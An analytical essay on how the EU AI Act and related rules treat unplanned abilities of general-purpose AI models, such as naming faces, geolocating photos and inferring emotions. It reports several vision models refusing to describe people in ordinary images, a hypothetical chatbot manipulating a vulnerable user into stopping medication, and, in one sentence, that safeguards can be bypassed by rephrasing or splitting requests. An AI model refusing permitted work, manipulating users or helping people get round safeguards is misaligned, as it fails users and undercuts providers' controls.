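# How laws about specific technologies apply to abilities that general-purpose AI models pick up in training

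## Abilities that arise from general training, and the rules they meet

Legislators wrote rules for face recognition, emotion recognition, location tracking and lie detection on the assumption that each is a separate product, built and sold for a purpose. That used to be a fair assumption. A company that wanted to sell face recognition gathered photographs of faces, paid people to label them with names, trained a program on that single task and marketed the result. A general-purpose AI model, by contrast, is trained on broad data, can competently perform many distinct tasks and can be built into many products. The older rules cover some of these tasks. An unplanned capability is an ability that a model has although its developer did not set out to build it.

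The ability to name faces can be built deliberately or arise from general training. Google offers a service called Celebrity Recognition, built specifically to name famous faces. OpenAI trained a model called CLIP to match pictures from the internet with their captions, without using a dataset made for recognising faces. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) reports how well CLIP could name celebrities in photographs. Given 100 names to choose from, it picked the right one 59.2% of the time, compared with 1% for random guessing. With 1,000 names, it was right 43.3% of the time. The paper acknowledges that Google's service was better, but CLIP had picked up the skill from captions alone. Today's chatbots are built on vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text. These models acquire abilities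 from paired images and text in much the same way.

### How captions teach a model to guess a location

In supervised learning, the older method, people define the task by example. *Developing trustworthy AI applications with foundation models* (Mock, Schmidt and colleagues, 2024) explains this with speech recognition. The training data are recordings of sentences paired with their written text, and the algorithm adjusts the model until its total error against those labels is as small as possible. Labelling takes a lot of manual work, which limits the data, and the labels also determine what the model will be good for. Self-supervised learning avoids the manual work because the labels come from the data themselves. A developer can blank out a word in a sentence and have the model guess it, or take a picture and a caption from a web page and have the model judge whether they belong together.

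Radford and colleagues trained CLIP to match images with their captions. They collected 400 million image-caption pairs by searching for 500,000 words and phrases, aiming to cover as many visual ideas as they could. The model turned each image and each caption into a list of numbers. In each batch of 32,768 pairs, the training algorithm adjusted the model so that true pairs had similar lists and the other possible pairings, more than a billion of them, had dissimilar ones.

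Suppose one of those pairs is a holiday photograph with a caption about the trams in Lisbon. Recognising a tram helps to tell that caption from 32,767 others, and so does recognising the tiles on the wall, the Portuguese on the shop sign and the flag over the door. Over hundreds of millions of pairs, the algorithm strengthens whatever internal patterns reduce the error, including patterns for flags, scripts, road markings and building styles. Together, these patterns allow a fair guess at where someone took a photograph, though none of them is a location finder by itself.

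Radford and colleagues found that CLIP could make such guesses, and their check for duplicates suggests that it was doing more than recalling photographs from its training data. In one geolocation test, 21.5% of the pictures had also appeared in the training data, but the overlap raised accuracy by only 0.2%. Many of the duplicates' training captions did not mention the place.

Users can turn a general-purpose model into a specific tool without further training. CLIP scores a picture against whatever captions someone types in, so a list of countries makes it a geolocation tool and a list of emotions makes it an emotion classifier. With a vision-language model, the user can ask a question instead of supplying a list.

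Models pick up abilities unevenly this way. CLIP was close to chance at judging how far away the nearest car was, and it read handwritten digits less accurately than a very simple program did. Radford and colleagues traced both failures to training data that contained few or no examples of these tasks. The abilities therefore depend on what is in the data, and CLIP's 400 million captions are too many for anyone to read. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write more generally that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

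### What "nobody built it" can mean

The phrase can describe a developer who did not know of the ability, one who knew and did not want it, or one who knew and left it in, and the difference often matters legally.

Developers often don't know everything a model can do when they release it. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) argues that a model might do well at so many tasks that testing all of them is nearly impossible. Users then find abilities the developer missed. For example, users discovered that language models solve problems much better when told to reason step by step. Models also gain abilities after release, when customers train them further on their own data or connect them to a search engine. The paper quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, as saying that a developer has to put a model in front of a million people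 before discovering some of the things it can do.

Other developers suspect that a model has an ability they would rather it lacked. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. Safeguards, such as refusal training, output filtering or account monitoring, are meant to keep a model from using an ability it has. The ability usually remains, and users can sometimes still reach it by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps.

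Developers can sometimes keep an ability out of a model altogether by filtering its training data. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained three models of 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) on differently filtered data. It showed that filtering could remove knowledge used as a stand-in for the kind useful in biological weapons. The same approach seems unlikely to work for the ability to work out where a picture was taken, because a model that had never learned flags, scripts or buildings would be bad at describing pictures.

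CLIP is an example of a model whose developers knew about its surveillance-related abilities and left them in. Radford and colleagues measured how well CLIP could name faces, listed geolocation and facial emotion recognition among the abilities that could serve surveillance, and still published the model's weights, meaning its trained parameters. They justified this by arguing that anyone who wanted to run face recognition could already get better tools. They also warned that the number of photographs a model needs to connect a face with a name would probably keep falling.

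Since that publication, the developer of a comparable model can hardly claim to be surprised by these particular abilities, which matters for liability. Anderljung and colleagues point out that it is much easier to hold a developer responsible for a dangerous model built for one narrow task than for a general-purpose model, because the developer of the narrow model plainly meant it to do what it does. With a general-purpose model, a court or regulator has to ask what the developer knew, and the answer changes from one model generation to the next.

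### Did the abilities appear suddenly?

Much of the research on unplanned capabilities is instead about whether they appear without warning as models grow. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. In one of its examples, arithmetic, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero on short sums until they reached about 13 billion parameters, and then improved sharply. If abilities appear this way, nobody can predict what a large model will do by extrapolating from the scores of smaller ones.

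In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that apparent jumps in ability come from how tests are scored. Suppose a model gets each digit of an answer right with probability p, and the answer has L digits. If the test gives credit only for a fully correct answer, the expected score is roughly p to the power L. For a five-digit answer, raising p from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9 moves the score from 3% to 17% to 59%, so steady progress looks like a sudden jump. More than 92% of the emergent abilities that researchers had claimed on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests, appeared under just two all-or-nothing scores. When Schaeffer and colleagues used partial-credit measures to rescore the models whose outputs they could get, the jumps smoothed out. They added that real jumps might still exist.

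Some of these jumps now appear to reflect real changes inside the model. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) reports work by Du and colleagues in which certain abilities appeared only once a model's general prediction error fell below a threshold, even when the abilities were measured with continuous scores. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports experiments on small models of 14 to 410 million parameters from Pythia, an existing suite of language models with checkpoints saved during training. With ten random starting points at each size, some abilities arrived abruptly, at moments that depended on the starting point. Barez and colleagues, writing in November 2026, conclude that the choice of score explains only part of the reported emergence. Which jumps reflect a real change inside the model is still an open question.

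Legislators can leave open whether abilities emerge suddenly, because a rule that names a technology runs into problems as soon as models have abilities that their developers did not list beforehand. The claim that models have such abilities is much weaker than the claim of sudden emergence. Wei and colleagues made the weaker claim too, writing that the tasks are not explicitly part of the training and that the full range of what models can do is probably unknown. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) observes that some researchers use the word "emergent" to mean no more than this.

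CLIP shows that a model's abilities can go unnoticed even when they don't appear suddenly. Its performance improved smoothly and predictably with computing power, but Radford and colleagues still wrote that many abilities of such models become clear only after someone tests for them. Forecasters can use a smooth trend only if someone has thought to measure the ability in question. Whether abilities appear suddenly still matters for rules that depend on a model's size or measured abilities, because those rules rely on forecasts.

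### The AI Act in outline

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is the broadest law that applies to these abilities. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the text as the EU amended it in July 2026. The Act has four main sets of rules. The first, in Article 5, bans certain ways of supplying or using AI, called prohibited practices; the newest prohibition, concerning sexual images of real people, began to apply on 2 December 2026. The second allows high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, but sets detailed requirements for them. The third requires transparency from certain other systems, for example by requiring that people be told when they are talking to a machine. The fourth places duties on suppliers of general-purpose AI models.

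The first three layers apply to AI systems and the last to models. A model is the trained network, and a system is the product built around it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access. In the Act's terms, ChatGPT is a general-purpose AI system, which means a product that is based on a general-purpose AI model and can serve many purposes.

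Unplanned capabilities arise in the model during training, but Article 5 covers only systems. The same model may be used in a chatbot that refuses to name strangers in photographs and in another company's product that names them, so any ban has to be applied product by product.

### The parts of a technology-specific rule

Rules for a particular technology tend to combine some or all of five parts: a named function, a purpose, a kind of input data, a setting and a responsible actor. The Act's rules on emotion recognition have all five.

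| Part | In the rule on emotion recognition |
|---|---|
| Function | Identifying or inferring emotions or intentions |
| Purpose | The system must be "for the purpose of" doing so |
| Input data | Biometric data |
| Setting | Workplaces and education, where Article 5 bans the inference of emotions, with medical and safety exceptions |
| Responsible actor | Whoever supplies the system for this purpose, and whoever uses it |

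The Act defines biometric data as personal data produced by specific technical processing of a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. It defines a provider as anyone who develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and supplies it under their own name. A deployer is anyone who uses an AI system under their authority, except for personal, non-professional activity. For example, an employer who runs interview videos through a chatbot is a deployer, but someone who uploads a friend's photograph at home out of curiosity is not.

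A general-purpose system can fall outside the rule by not meeting any one part of the definition. For example, software that detects anger in the wording of an email is not an emotion recognition system under the Act if it uses no biometric data, however accurate it is. Guessing where someone photographed an empty street doesn't use biometric data either.

Purpose causes the most difficulty. A use-based, or application-based, rule imposes duties that depend on what people use a system for or the setting they use it in, and most of the Act works this way. Mock and colleagues noted that the draft Act sorted AI applications into risk levels by their purpose, not their underlying technology. A capability-based rule imposes duties that depend on what a model or system can do. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model is closer to this approach, since it depends on whether the model can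 competently perform a wide range of tasks, regardless of how the provider puts it on the market.

Under the Act, a system's intended purpose is the use its provider specifies in instructions, marketing and technical documents. Providers of general-purpose systems write those documents without knowing everything the systems can do, and may not want to mention some of the abilities they do know about. The Act partly addresses this through the concept of reasonably foreseeable misuse, meaning use outside the intended purpose that can be expected from ordinary human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, but only some of its provisions refer to such misuse.

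## How the EU AI Act applies to a system with no fixed purpose

Article 5 of the AI Act lists ten prohibited practices. For most, it bans placing an AI system on the market, putting it into service and using it. Placing on the market means making a system available in the EU for the first time in the course of business, whether or not customers pay. Putting into service means supplying a system to a deployer for first use, or starting to use one's own, "for its intended purpose". The Act doesn't define use. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) count online access as supply, so an American company that offers Europeans a chatbot through a programming interface has placed it on the market.

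### What each ban depends on

Article 5, which Osborne Clarke reproduces with the July 2026 amendments, sets several tests for whether a system falls under a ban. The two newest bans, on non-consensual sexual images and child sexual abuse material, have their own test. The other eight bans fall into four groups.

| Points of Article 5(1) | Key words | Effect on a general-purpose system |
|---|---|---|
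| (a) manipulation; (b) exploiting vulnerabilities | "with the objective, or the effect" | Covers distorted behaviour that nobody planned, if significant harm results or is reasonably likely |
| (c) social scoring | "with the social score leading to" unfair treatment | Depends mostly on what someone does with the score |
| (d) predicting crime from profiles; (e) scraping faces; (f) inferring emotions at work or in education; (g) inferring sensitive traits from biometric data | "putting into service for this specific purpose" | Covers the user; the supplier's position is unclear |
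| (h) live remote biometric identification in public places for law enforcement | "the use of" | Covers the user and not the supplier |

The word "effect" matters most for unplanned capabilities. Suppose a companion chatbot, tuned to keep people talking, persuades a user with a severe mental illness to stop taking medication. The provider never intended this, but under points (a) and (b) the effect is enough. Point (a) also requires the system to use subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", and a provider could argue that a habit picked up from training data is not purposeful. Point (b) does not include the word "purposefully" and applies when a system exploits a vulnerability due to age, disability or a social or economic situation, so it may be easier to apply here.

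Points (d) to (g) are harder to interpret. Grammatically, "for this specific purpose" limits only "putting into service", not placing on the market. But when the European Commission discusses face scraping, it applies the phrase to both. On that reading, the ban doesn't cover every tool that someone could use to build a face database, and a general assistant that can write a scraping program would probably fall outside it.

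However, the same Guidelines suggest in a footnote that, for placing on the market, a system may count as inferring emotions if "the technology is capable of inferring emotions". Any assistant that can comment on a facial expression would meet that description. But a footnote is weak support for such a broad reading, and the ban also requires a workplace or an educational institution. A product sold to everyone is not tied to either setting until a customer uses it there.

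Point (h) is much clearer. If a police force connects a general-purpose system to live street cameras and a database of faces, the force may breach Article 5. The company that supplied the system does not breach point (h), even if it knew exactly what the police planned, though other parts of the Act may apply to the company.

### Whose purpose counts

Article 3 defines emotion recognition systems, biometric categorisation systems and remote biometric identification systems as systems "for the purpose of" doing something with biometric data. Biometric categorisation means assigning people to categories based on that data, and remote biometric identification means identifying people without their active involvement by comparing their data with a reference database. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI system refers to a "capability to serve a variety of purposes", but it doesn't settle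 whether a system that can serve one of these purposes is also "for" it.

One answer is to classify a system by the purpose stated in the provider's documents. An assistant marketed for writing and programming would then not be an emotion recognition system, however well it infers emotions from faces. "Intended purpose" works this way in the rest of the Act, and providers can tell before release which rules apply.

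But the three definitions don't use the term "intended purpose", although the Act defines it a few lines earlier. A court could therefore look at what the deployer is trying to do, and a general assistant would then become an emotion recognition system once an employer set it to watch faces. Looking at the deployer's aim seems the better reading for the bans on use. Points (g) and (h) incorporate the definitions, so if only the provider's documents counted, a deployer could avoid both bans by choosing a tool whose maker had never mentioned the function. The European Commission similarly reads "use" in Article 5 to include any misuse, whether or not the provider could have foreseen it.

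Point (f) doesn't use the defined term and refers instead to "AI systems to infer emotions". *Governing Mental-State Inference* (2026), a paper on rules for systems that infer what people feel or think, notes that this wording also omits the condition about biometric data, which the Commission still reads into point (f). The paper calls the resulting gap functional and not absolute, since other provisions may still apply.

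### The Commission's guidance on general-purpose systems

In section 2.7 of its 2025 Guidelines, the European Commission says that the bans apply to every AI system, whether it has one intended purpose or many. Deployers must not use any system in a banned way or bypass a provider's safeguards to do so. Providers must not supply systems that are "reasonably likely to behave or be directly used" in a banned way.

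The Commission expects providers to build in effective safeguards that others can verify. Providers need only address behaviour and misuse they can reasonably foresee, using measures that are feasible and proportionate for the particular system. They should also exclude banned uses in their contracts and cover proper use and human oversight in their instructions. For a chatbot that might manipulate people, the Commission's list includes safe design, technical safeguards, restrictions on use and user controls, all in place before release.

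The Commission expects less of providers for points (d) to (h), where the ban depends on a very specific purpose. Its example is a general-purpose system that can recognise emotions. The provider may have no way to know whether a customer is using that function in an office, or whether the medical or safety exception applies. Such a provider may rely mainly on its terms of use and instructions. If it learns from a report or from checks on its own platform that a customer is breaking the rules, it should act. Any monitoring must not become general surveillance of customers.

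This is a sensible division of labour, but the Act's text supports it better for some bans than for others. The Commission mainly argues that providers must have duties of their own because Article 5 bans placing a system on the market and putting it into service, as well as using it. That argument works well for points (a) and (b), where a system's effect can be enough for the ban to apply and it makes sense to hold responsible a provider who could easily have prevented that effect. It works less well for points (d) to (g), none of which mentions feasible safeguards, terms of use or reasonably foreseeable misuse, even though the Act defines the last of these. The Commission also accepts elsewhere in the Guidelines that authorities should read the bans narrowly, because breaches carry the highest fines.

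The July 2026 amendment included a test of foreseeability and safeguards in the new bans on sexual material but did not add one to the older bans. A provider can therefore argue that the older bans contain no such test. A regulator can answer that the test narrows the new bans, because under it supply "is only prohibited" in certain cases, which implies that a ban without the test would reach further.

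The Guidelines don't bind anyone, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation. They will still matter in practice, because the Commission asks national authorities to draw on them so that similar cases are decided the same way across the EU. A provider that follows them has a good argument that it acted responsibly. But for points (d) to (g), it is uncertain whether a provider that ignores the Guidelines has broken the law.

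### Is an encoded photograph biometric data?

Several of the bans also depend on biometric data, which the Act defines as requiring "specific technical processing" of a person's characteristics. A purpose-built face analysis program plainly does this when it finds a face, measures features such as the distance between the eyes, and stores the result as a template. A general-purpose model's processing is less targeted. Like CLIP, it turns the whole photograph into lists of numbers, processing the background in the same way as the face. In many vision-language models, this happens before the user's question can affect the result.

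In *What is an emotion recognition system under the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act*, the law firm Bird & Bird describes biometric data as perhaps the most important and least clear part of the definition of emotion recognition. The difficulty is the word "specific". If any encoding of a photograph of a person is enough, the word adds nothing to the definition, and every holiday picture someone uploads to a chatbot becomes biometric data. But if ordinary encoding is never enough, a company could escape the rules by replacing its face analysis program with a general model that gives the same answers.

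The examples in the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) suggest a middle course between these results. The draft treats a system that infers emotions from facial expressions, posture or typing rhythm as using biometric data. A system that tracks a person by their red scarf does not use biometric data, and neither does a content moderation tool that scans pictures for extreme material. Under the draft, biometric data can be images as well as templates. The classification in each example depends on whether the output draws on the person's face, body or behaviour, not on how the software represents a picture internally.

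Under this approach, the same photograph and encoding in a vision-language model can count as biometric data for one question and not for another. Answering "Does she look upset?" requires information about her face, but answering "What colour is her scarf?" does not. The approach suits a ban on use, because an authority can check what the deployer asked. It gives a provider little help before release, because no deployer has asked the model anything yet.

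The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines biometric data more narrowly than the AI Act does. Article 4(14) of the GDPR has nearly the same wording but adds that the data must "allow or confirm the unique identification" of the person. Recital 51, part of the GDPR's explanatory preamble, adds that photographs count only when processed by specific technical means that allow identification or authentication. Interpretations of biometric data still diverge, which Czarnocki, a researcher at KU Leuven, attributes to ambiguities in Article 4(14), Article 9(1) and Recital 51.

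The AI Act's definition of biometric data leaves out the GDPR's condition about identification. The European Commission treats the omission as deliberate, because the Act also covers systems that sort people or read their emotions without identifying them. But under Recital 14, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 14 Biometric data*, the term "should be interpreted in light of" the GDPR's definition. If the Court took this to mean that the data must be able to identify someone, a camera that reported only that "someone in the third row is upset" might fall outside the emotion rules.

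The Commission probably has the stronger argument. The next sentence of Recital 14 lists both identification and emotion recognition as uses of biometric data, and an identification requirement would fit badly with that list. Data can therefore count as biometric under the AI Act without receiving the GDPR's special protection for biometric data, although the GDPR's ordinary rules on personal data still apply.

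### A webcam in a classroom

Suppose a secondary school subscribes to a general-purpose assistant that accepts video. A teacher points a webcam at the class and has the assistant list, every five minutes, which pupils look bored or upset, so the teacher can adjust the lesson. The provider sells the assistant for office work and has never mentioned schools or emotions.

The school is the deployer. According to the European Commission, employees who act within an organisation's procedures and under its control are not deployers themselves. A teacher who did this with a private account and without the school's knowledge could count as the deployer, because the teacher would still be using the assistant for professional work.

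The next step is to decide whether the assistant infers emotions. Detecting that a student looks upset clearly counts. Boredom isn't among the Act's examples, but that list is open-ended, and the European Commission includes "bored" among the emotions that a smart watch might monitor. Describing the system as an attention monitor is unlikely to help the school in Germany, where *Prohibited practices*, from the telecommunications regulator Bundesnetzagentur, gives a system that monitors students' attention as an example of the banned practice.

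The legality of the system can depend on the teacher's instruction, even if the camera, the assistant and the pupils stay the same. If the teacher had the assistant report only whose eyes were closed or who was smiling, it would be detecting an apparent expression, which the Act does not treat as emotion recognition. Detecting tiredness doesn't count as emotion recognition either, because the Act treats fatigue as a physical state. The ban would apply again if the school used the closed eyes or missing smiles to conclude that a pupil was bored or unhappy.

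The remaining conditions are easier to apply. The assistant judges pupils' mood from their faces and posture, which the Commission considers biometric data, and it is used in a school. The exception for medical or safety reasons does not cover adjusting a lesson. If the assistant instead judged mood from the wording of pupils' essays, the Commission would not consider the data biometric, and the ban would not apply.

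The school therefore breaches Article 5 by using the system. The provider's permission is not a defence, and the European Commission considers that a ban in the provider's terms wouldn't change the deployer's responsibility either.

The provider probably doesn't breach Article 5 on these facts, at least if its terms exclude the practice. It sold a general product, didn't encourage the practice and couldn't have known about the classroom. If its terms don't cover banned uses, it has fallen short of what the Commission expects, but point (f) doesn't require the provider to exclude those uses in its terms. To show a breach, an authority would have to argue that an assistant able to read faces is already an "AI system to infer emotions" in schools, and little more than the Commission's footnote supports that argument.

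Two changes to the facts would bring the provider closer to a breach. If it advertised the assistant to schools as a way to see how pupils feel, both the school and the provider would be responsible. If parents reported the practice and the provider did nothing, it would be ignoring the Guidelines. The legal basis for a penalty is weaker in the second case, because placing on the market means the *first* supply of a system in the EU, and that happened before anyone complained. The Commission answers that systems must remain compliant throughout their life, which is a reasonable policy but hard to find in the words of point (f).

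Many schools would buy a classroom product that an education company had built on another firm's model. The education company would then be the provider of a system with an obvious banned purpose, and the school would be its deployer. Article 5 covers systems, so it would not apply to the firm that supplied only the model.

### People who use AI at home

Unlike the school, a parent who uses the same assistant on a child doing homework is not a deployer, because Article 3(4) excludes personal, non-professional activity from the definition. Article 2(10) also exempts people from deployers' obligations when they use AI in a purely personal way. The European Commission requires the activity to be both personal and non-professional. Freelancers, journalists and doctors at work don't qualify, nor does anyone who regularly earns money from the activity. Crime doesn't count as purely personal even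 when the offender gains nothing. If someone breaks only data protection or consumer law, the exclusion still applies, and the breach falls under that other law.

This exclusion covers the user but not the product. In one of the Commission's examples, an autistic person who uses an emotion recognition system in private life has no duties under the Act, but the system's provider must still meet the requirements for high-risk systems. Providers also remain responsible under Article 5 when they release a system under a free and open-source licence.

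This arrangement works reasonably well for a specialised product, because the provider's purpose is plain and the law can regulate the provider. It works less well for general-purpose systems. Someone who uses a chatbot at home to guess from a photograph whether a colleague is gay is not a deployer, so the ban on use in point (g) doesn't apply. The ban on supply may not apply either, because the provider never put the chatbot into service for that specific purpose. The exclusion for private users therefore matters most for the bans where the provider's duties are least certain. Data protection law and ordinary criminal law may still cover some of this conduct.

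### The high-risk route

The Act treats many uses that Article 5 does not ban as high-risk. Under Article 6, a system is high-risk if its intended purpose includes one of the uses in Annex III, which covers eight areas such as employment, education, essential services and policing. Annex III includes emotion recognition outside workplaces and schools, and inside them for medical or safety reasons. The Act therefore allows a call centre to analyse customers' voices for anger, but the system must meet requirements such as those on data quality, transparency and human oversight.

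The high-risk category depends on a system's intended purpose. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published in May 2026, try to prevent general-purpose systems from escaping the category by having no particular purpose. They treat a provider as intending high-risk uses if it presents its system as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude those uses, particularly where the system's abilities make them feasible and foreseeable. Excluding a use in the terms of service isn't enough if the company's advertising or examples promote it.

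The definition of intended purpose gives this approach some support, because it depends on what the provider specifies, and a claim that an assistant can help with anything is a kind of specification. Treating silence as intention still goes beyond the ordinary meaning of "specified". The draft also repeats the rule that a system is not high-risk if its intended purpose does not include a listed use. A provider can satisfy both parts of the draft by clearly excluding high-risk uses wherever it describes the system, and most providers of general assistants have a strong incentive to do so.

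Under Article 25, a business that changes the intended purpose of a general-purpose system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's obligations. For example, a shop might use an assistant to judge from camera footage which customers are angry, although the assistant's terms exclude emotion recognition. The shop could then become responsible for documenting and testing a system whose underlying model it can't inspect. It is unclear, however, whether typing a new kind of request "modifies" a system's intended purpose or merely ignores it. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

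The draft treats linked systems as one when they serve a high-risk purpose together, so dividing the work between several AI agents doesn't avoid the high-risk category. It also requires the provider to classify the system before release, under the supervision of the authorities.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the July amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery. *Draft High-Risk Guidelines* (2026), from the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, still describes the classification guidelines as a draft and gives the end of 2026 as the planned date for a final version. The shop already has a lighter duty under the Act's transparency rules, which since August 2026 have required deployers to tell people when an emotion recognition system is operating on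 them.

The high-risk list in Annex III is easier to update than the bans in Article 5. The European Commission can add uses to the list itself, provided they fall within its eight areas and carry risks at least as great as those of the uses already listed. Changing the bans requires new legislation. The Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), its first annual review of both lists, records that most Member States taking part saw no need to amend the bans. Several respondents to its public consultation wanted the ban on emotion recognition extended, for example to migration. The Commission found too little evidence for an immediate change and kept the subject under review.

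### Fines, authorities and cases

A breach of Article 5 can lead to a fine of up to €35 million or, for a company, 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The school in the example may be fined much less. According to the European Commission, each Member State decides whether and how far its public bodies can be fined, so a state school might be fined in one country but not in another.

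The eight original bans have applied since 2 February 2025, and the two on sexual material since 2 December 2026. Published accounts differ on when authorities could first enforce the original eight. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* gives 2 August 2025. The European Commission's May 2026 review gives 2 August 2026, and its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced the start of enforcement on that date.

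That announcement also shows that the role of the AI Office, the Commission's own AI regulator, has grown. The 2025 Guidelines had assigned enforcement of the bans to national market surveillance authorities and, for EU institutions, to the European Data Protection Supervisor. Following the 2026 amendment, the AI Office enforces the rules for systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and for AI built into very large online platforms and search engines designated under the EU's Digital Services Act. National authorities deal with other systems.

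The AI Office therefore supervises the best-known chatbots, because the same companies make the models and the products. A national authority would supervise a classroom monitor that a small education company had built on someone else's model. It is less clear who is responsible when a school misuses a chatbot, because the AI Office supervises the system but the school committed the breach. The AI Office's complaint tool covers infringements by providers. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can also complain to a national market surveillance authority.

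The AI Office can demand documents, get access to models for evaluation and order corrections, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Such access could matter a great deal for unplanned capabilities, because a regulator could test what a system does instead of relying on the provider's description of its purpose.

National enforcement started slowly. Member States were supposed to name their authorities by 2 August 2025, but the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) found that the Commission's list of national contact points covered only eight of the 27 in March 2026. Two months later, the European Commission reported that countries were still designating authorities and that Member States had cited a lack of practical experience and concrete cases for judging the bans. No authority appears to have announced a decision or fine under Article 5 by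 early December 2026, four months after the Commission's start date for enforcement.

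## Identifying people from photographs

A chatbot can identify a person in a photograph in several ways. It may recognize a celebrity because its training data included many captioned photographs of them. It may compare the photograph with a second, named one that the user supplies. It may also read a name badge in the picture or search the web. The law on face recognition treats these methods differently, even though each gives the user a name.

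### What general-purpose models can do with faces

Naming famous people from memory is the oldest of these abilities, and CLIP had it in 2021. In July 2023 *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI's GPT-4 could recognise mainly public figures, such as people with a Wikipedia page. It recognised Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, but not other employees. A model can only recall a face that appeared in its training data with a name attached, usually many times, so models could not identify most private individuals this way.

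A person doesn't have to be famous for a model to match two photographs of them. In *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Recognition*, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2025) showed pairs of face photographs to open models, whose weights anyone can download, and asked whether each pair showed the same person. They used 6,000 pairs from each of six collections. Half the pairs matched, so guessing would score 50%, and many of the models did no better than that. The best general-purpose model, Qwen2-VL-7B, averaged 81.1%, compared with 97.3% for a dedicated face-recognition network. The gap was fairly small on ordinary web photographs, at 93.3% against 99.8%. When the two pictures were taken 30 years apart, Qwen2-VL-7B fell to 66.0%, while the dedicated network still scored 98.3%.

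The general model's accuracy also varied more across ethnic groups. On a dataset designed to measure this, it scored 76.7% for white faces and 60.4% for African faces, while the dedicated network scored above 97% for every group.

In *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs*, Öztürk, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2026) had models rate from 0 to 100 how likely it was that two pictures showed the same person. They reported the equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where false matches and missed matches are equally common. Guessing would give a rate of 50%. The best general-purpose model had a rate of 8.5% on a collection with around 20 pictures or video frames per person, and 34.4% on a collection with three or four pictures per person.

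An error rate of 8.5% is far too high for searching a crowd, because comparing one face with 10,000 strangers would produce about 850 false matches. The method is also slow, because the model has to process every pair of pictures from scratch. Öztürk and colleagues needed about 20 days on a high-end graphics processor to run roughly 10,000 comparisons with one model. A dedicated system converts each face into a list of numbers once, then compares only the lists.

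These results are best read as the minimum that general-purpose models can do, because the models tested were small and the licences on the photograph collections kept Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel from testing commercial chatbots. *FaceXBench* (Narayan, VS and Patel, 2025) included GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro in its test of 5,000 multiple-choice questions about faces and found much room for improvement in both, but newer models have long since replaced them.

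A model can identify someone in a photograph by reading a badge, a caption or the number on a football shirt and connecting that text with the person. This requires no face recognition, so the model could still do it if a developer removed that ability completely.

### Refusals, and what they cost blind users

In March 2023 OpenAI began testing the image version of GPT-4 with Be My Eyes, a service that connects blind people with sighted volunteers who describe what a phone's camera shows. The model could do much of the volunteers' work and could also name some of the people in the images. OpenAI worried about this, partly because laws in Illinois and Europe require consent for some uses of biometric information. By July, according to *The New York Times*, the app had stopped giving blind testers information about faces. One tester, Jonathan Mosen, who had been using it to learn what people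 looked like, instead got a message that faces had been hidden for privacy reasons.

That September, OpenAI published a system card for GPT-4 with vision, a document describing the model's risks and safeguards. It reported that the model now refused more than 98% of requests to identify a person, in tests using pictures of celebrities, members of Congress and OpenAI employees. But the company also acknowledged that many blind testers had asked for descriptions of faces, and said it was developing a way for Be My Eyes to provide them without names.

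Other developers set similar limits. In 2024, Anthropic published standing instructions that told its Claude models to respond as if completely face-blind. No published test appears to measure how often today's leading chatbots name people from their faces alone, or how often they decline to do so.

A related problem is that some models refuse even to describe a person. *VISTA* (2026), an audit of six vision-language models, found that four of them, including OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, refused at most 2.2% of the time. Depending on the ethnic group of the person pictured, Phi-3.5-Vision refused between 49% and 65% of the time and Qwen2-VL between 35% and 51%. Both refused most often when the person was Asian. Qwen2-VL usually answered that people should not be judged by their appearance, which doesn't help a user who wants to know who has just entered the room. The other four models' low rates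 suggest that developers can avoid most of these refusals.

The ban on naming is harder to judge. A sighted person at a reception can recognise the mayor and old colleagues without asking anyone's permission, while a blind person relying on an assistant that won't identify faces can't. But a provider can't easily check that a user is blind, and stalkers could also use a tool that names strangers for blind users.

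Allowing the system to name public figures would restore part of what blind users lose, with little harm to privacy. But the system has to recognise a face before it can decide whether it belongs to a public figure, so the provider would be running face recognition on everyone and withholding most of the results. A blind user could instead supply named photographs of friends who had agreed to it. That would protect strangers better, but it is closer to the AI Act's definition of biometric identification.

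### Does a trained model contain a database?

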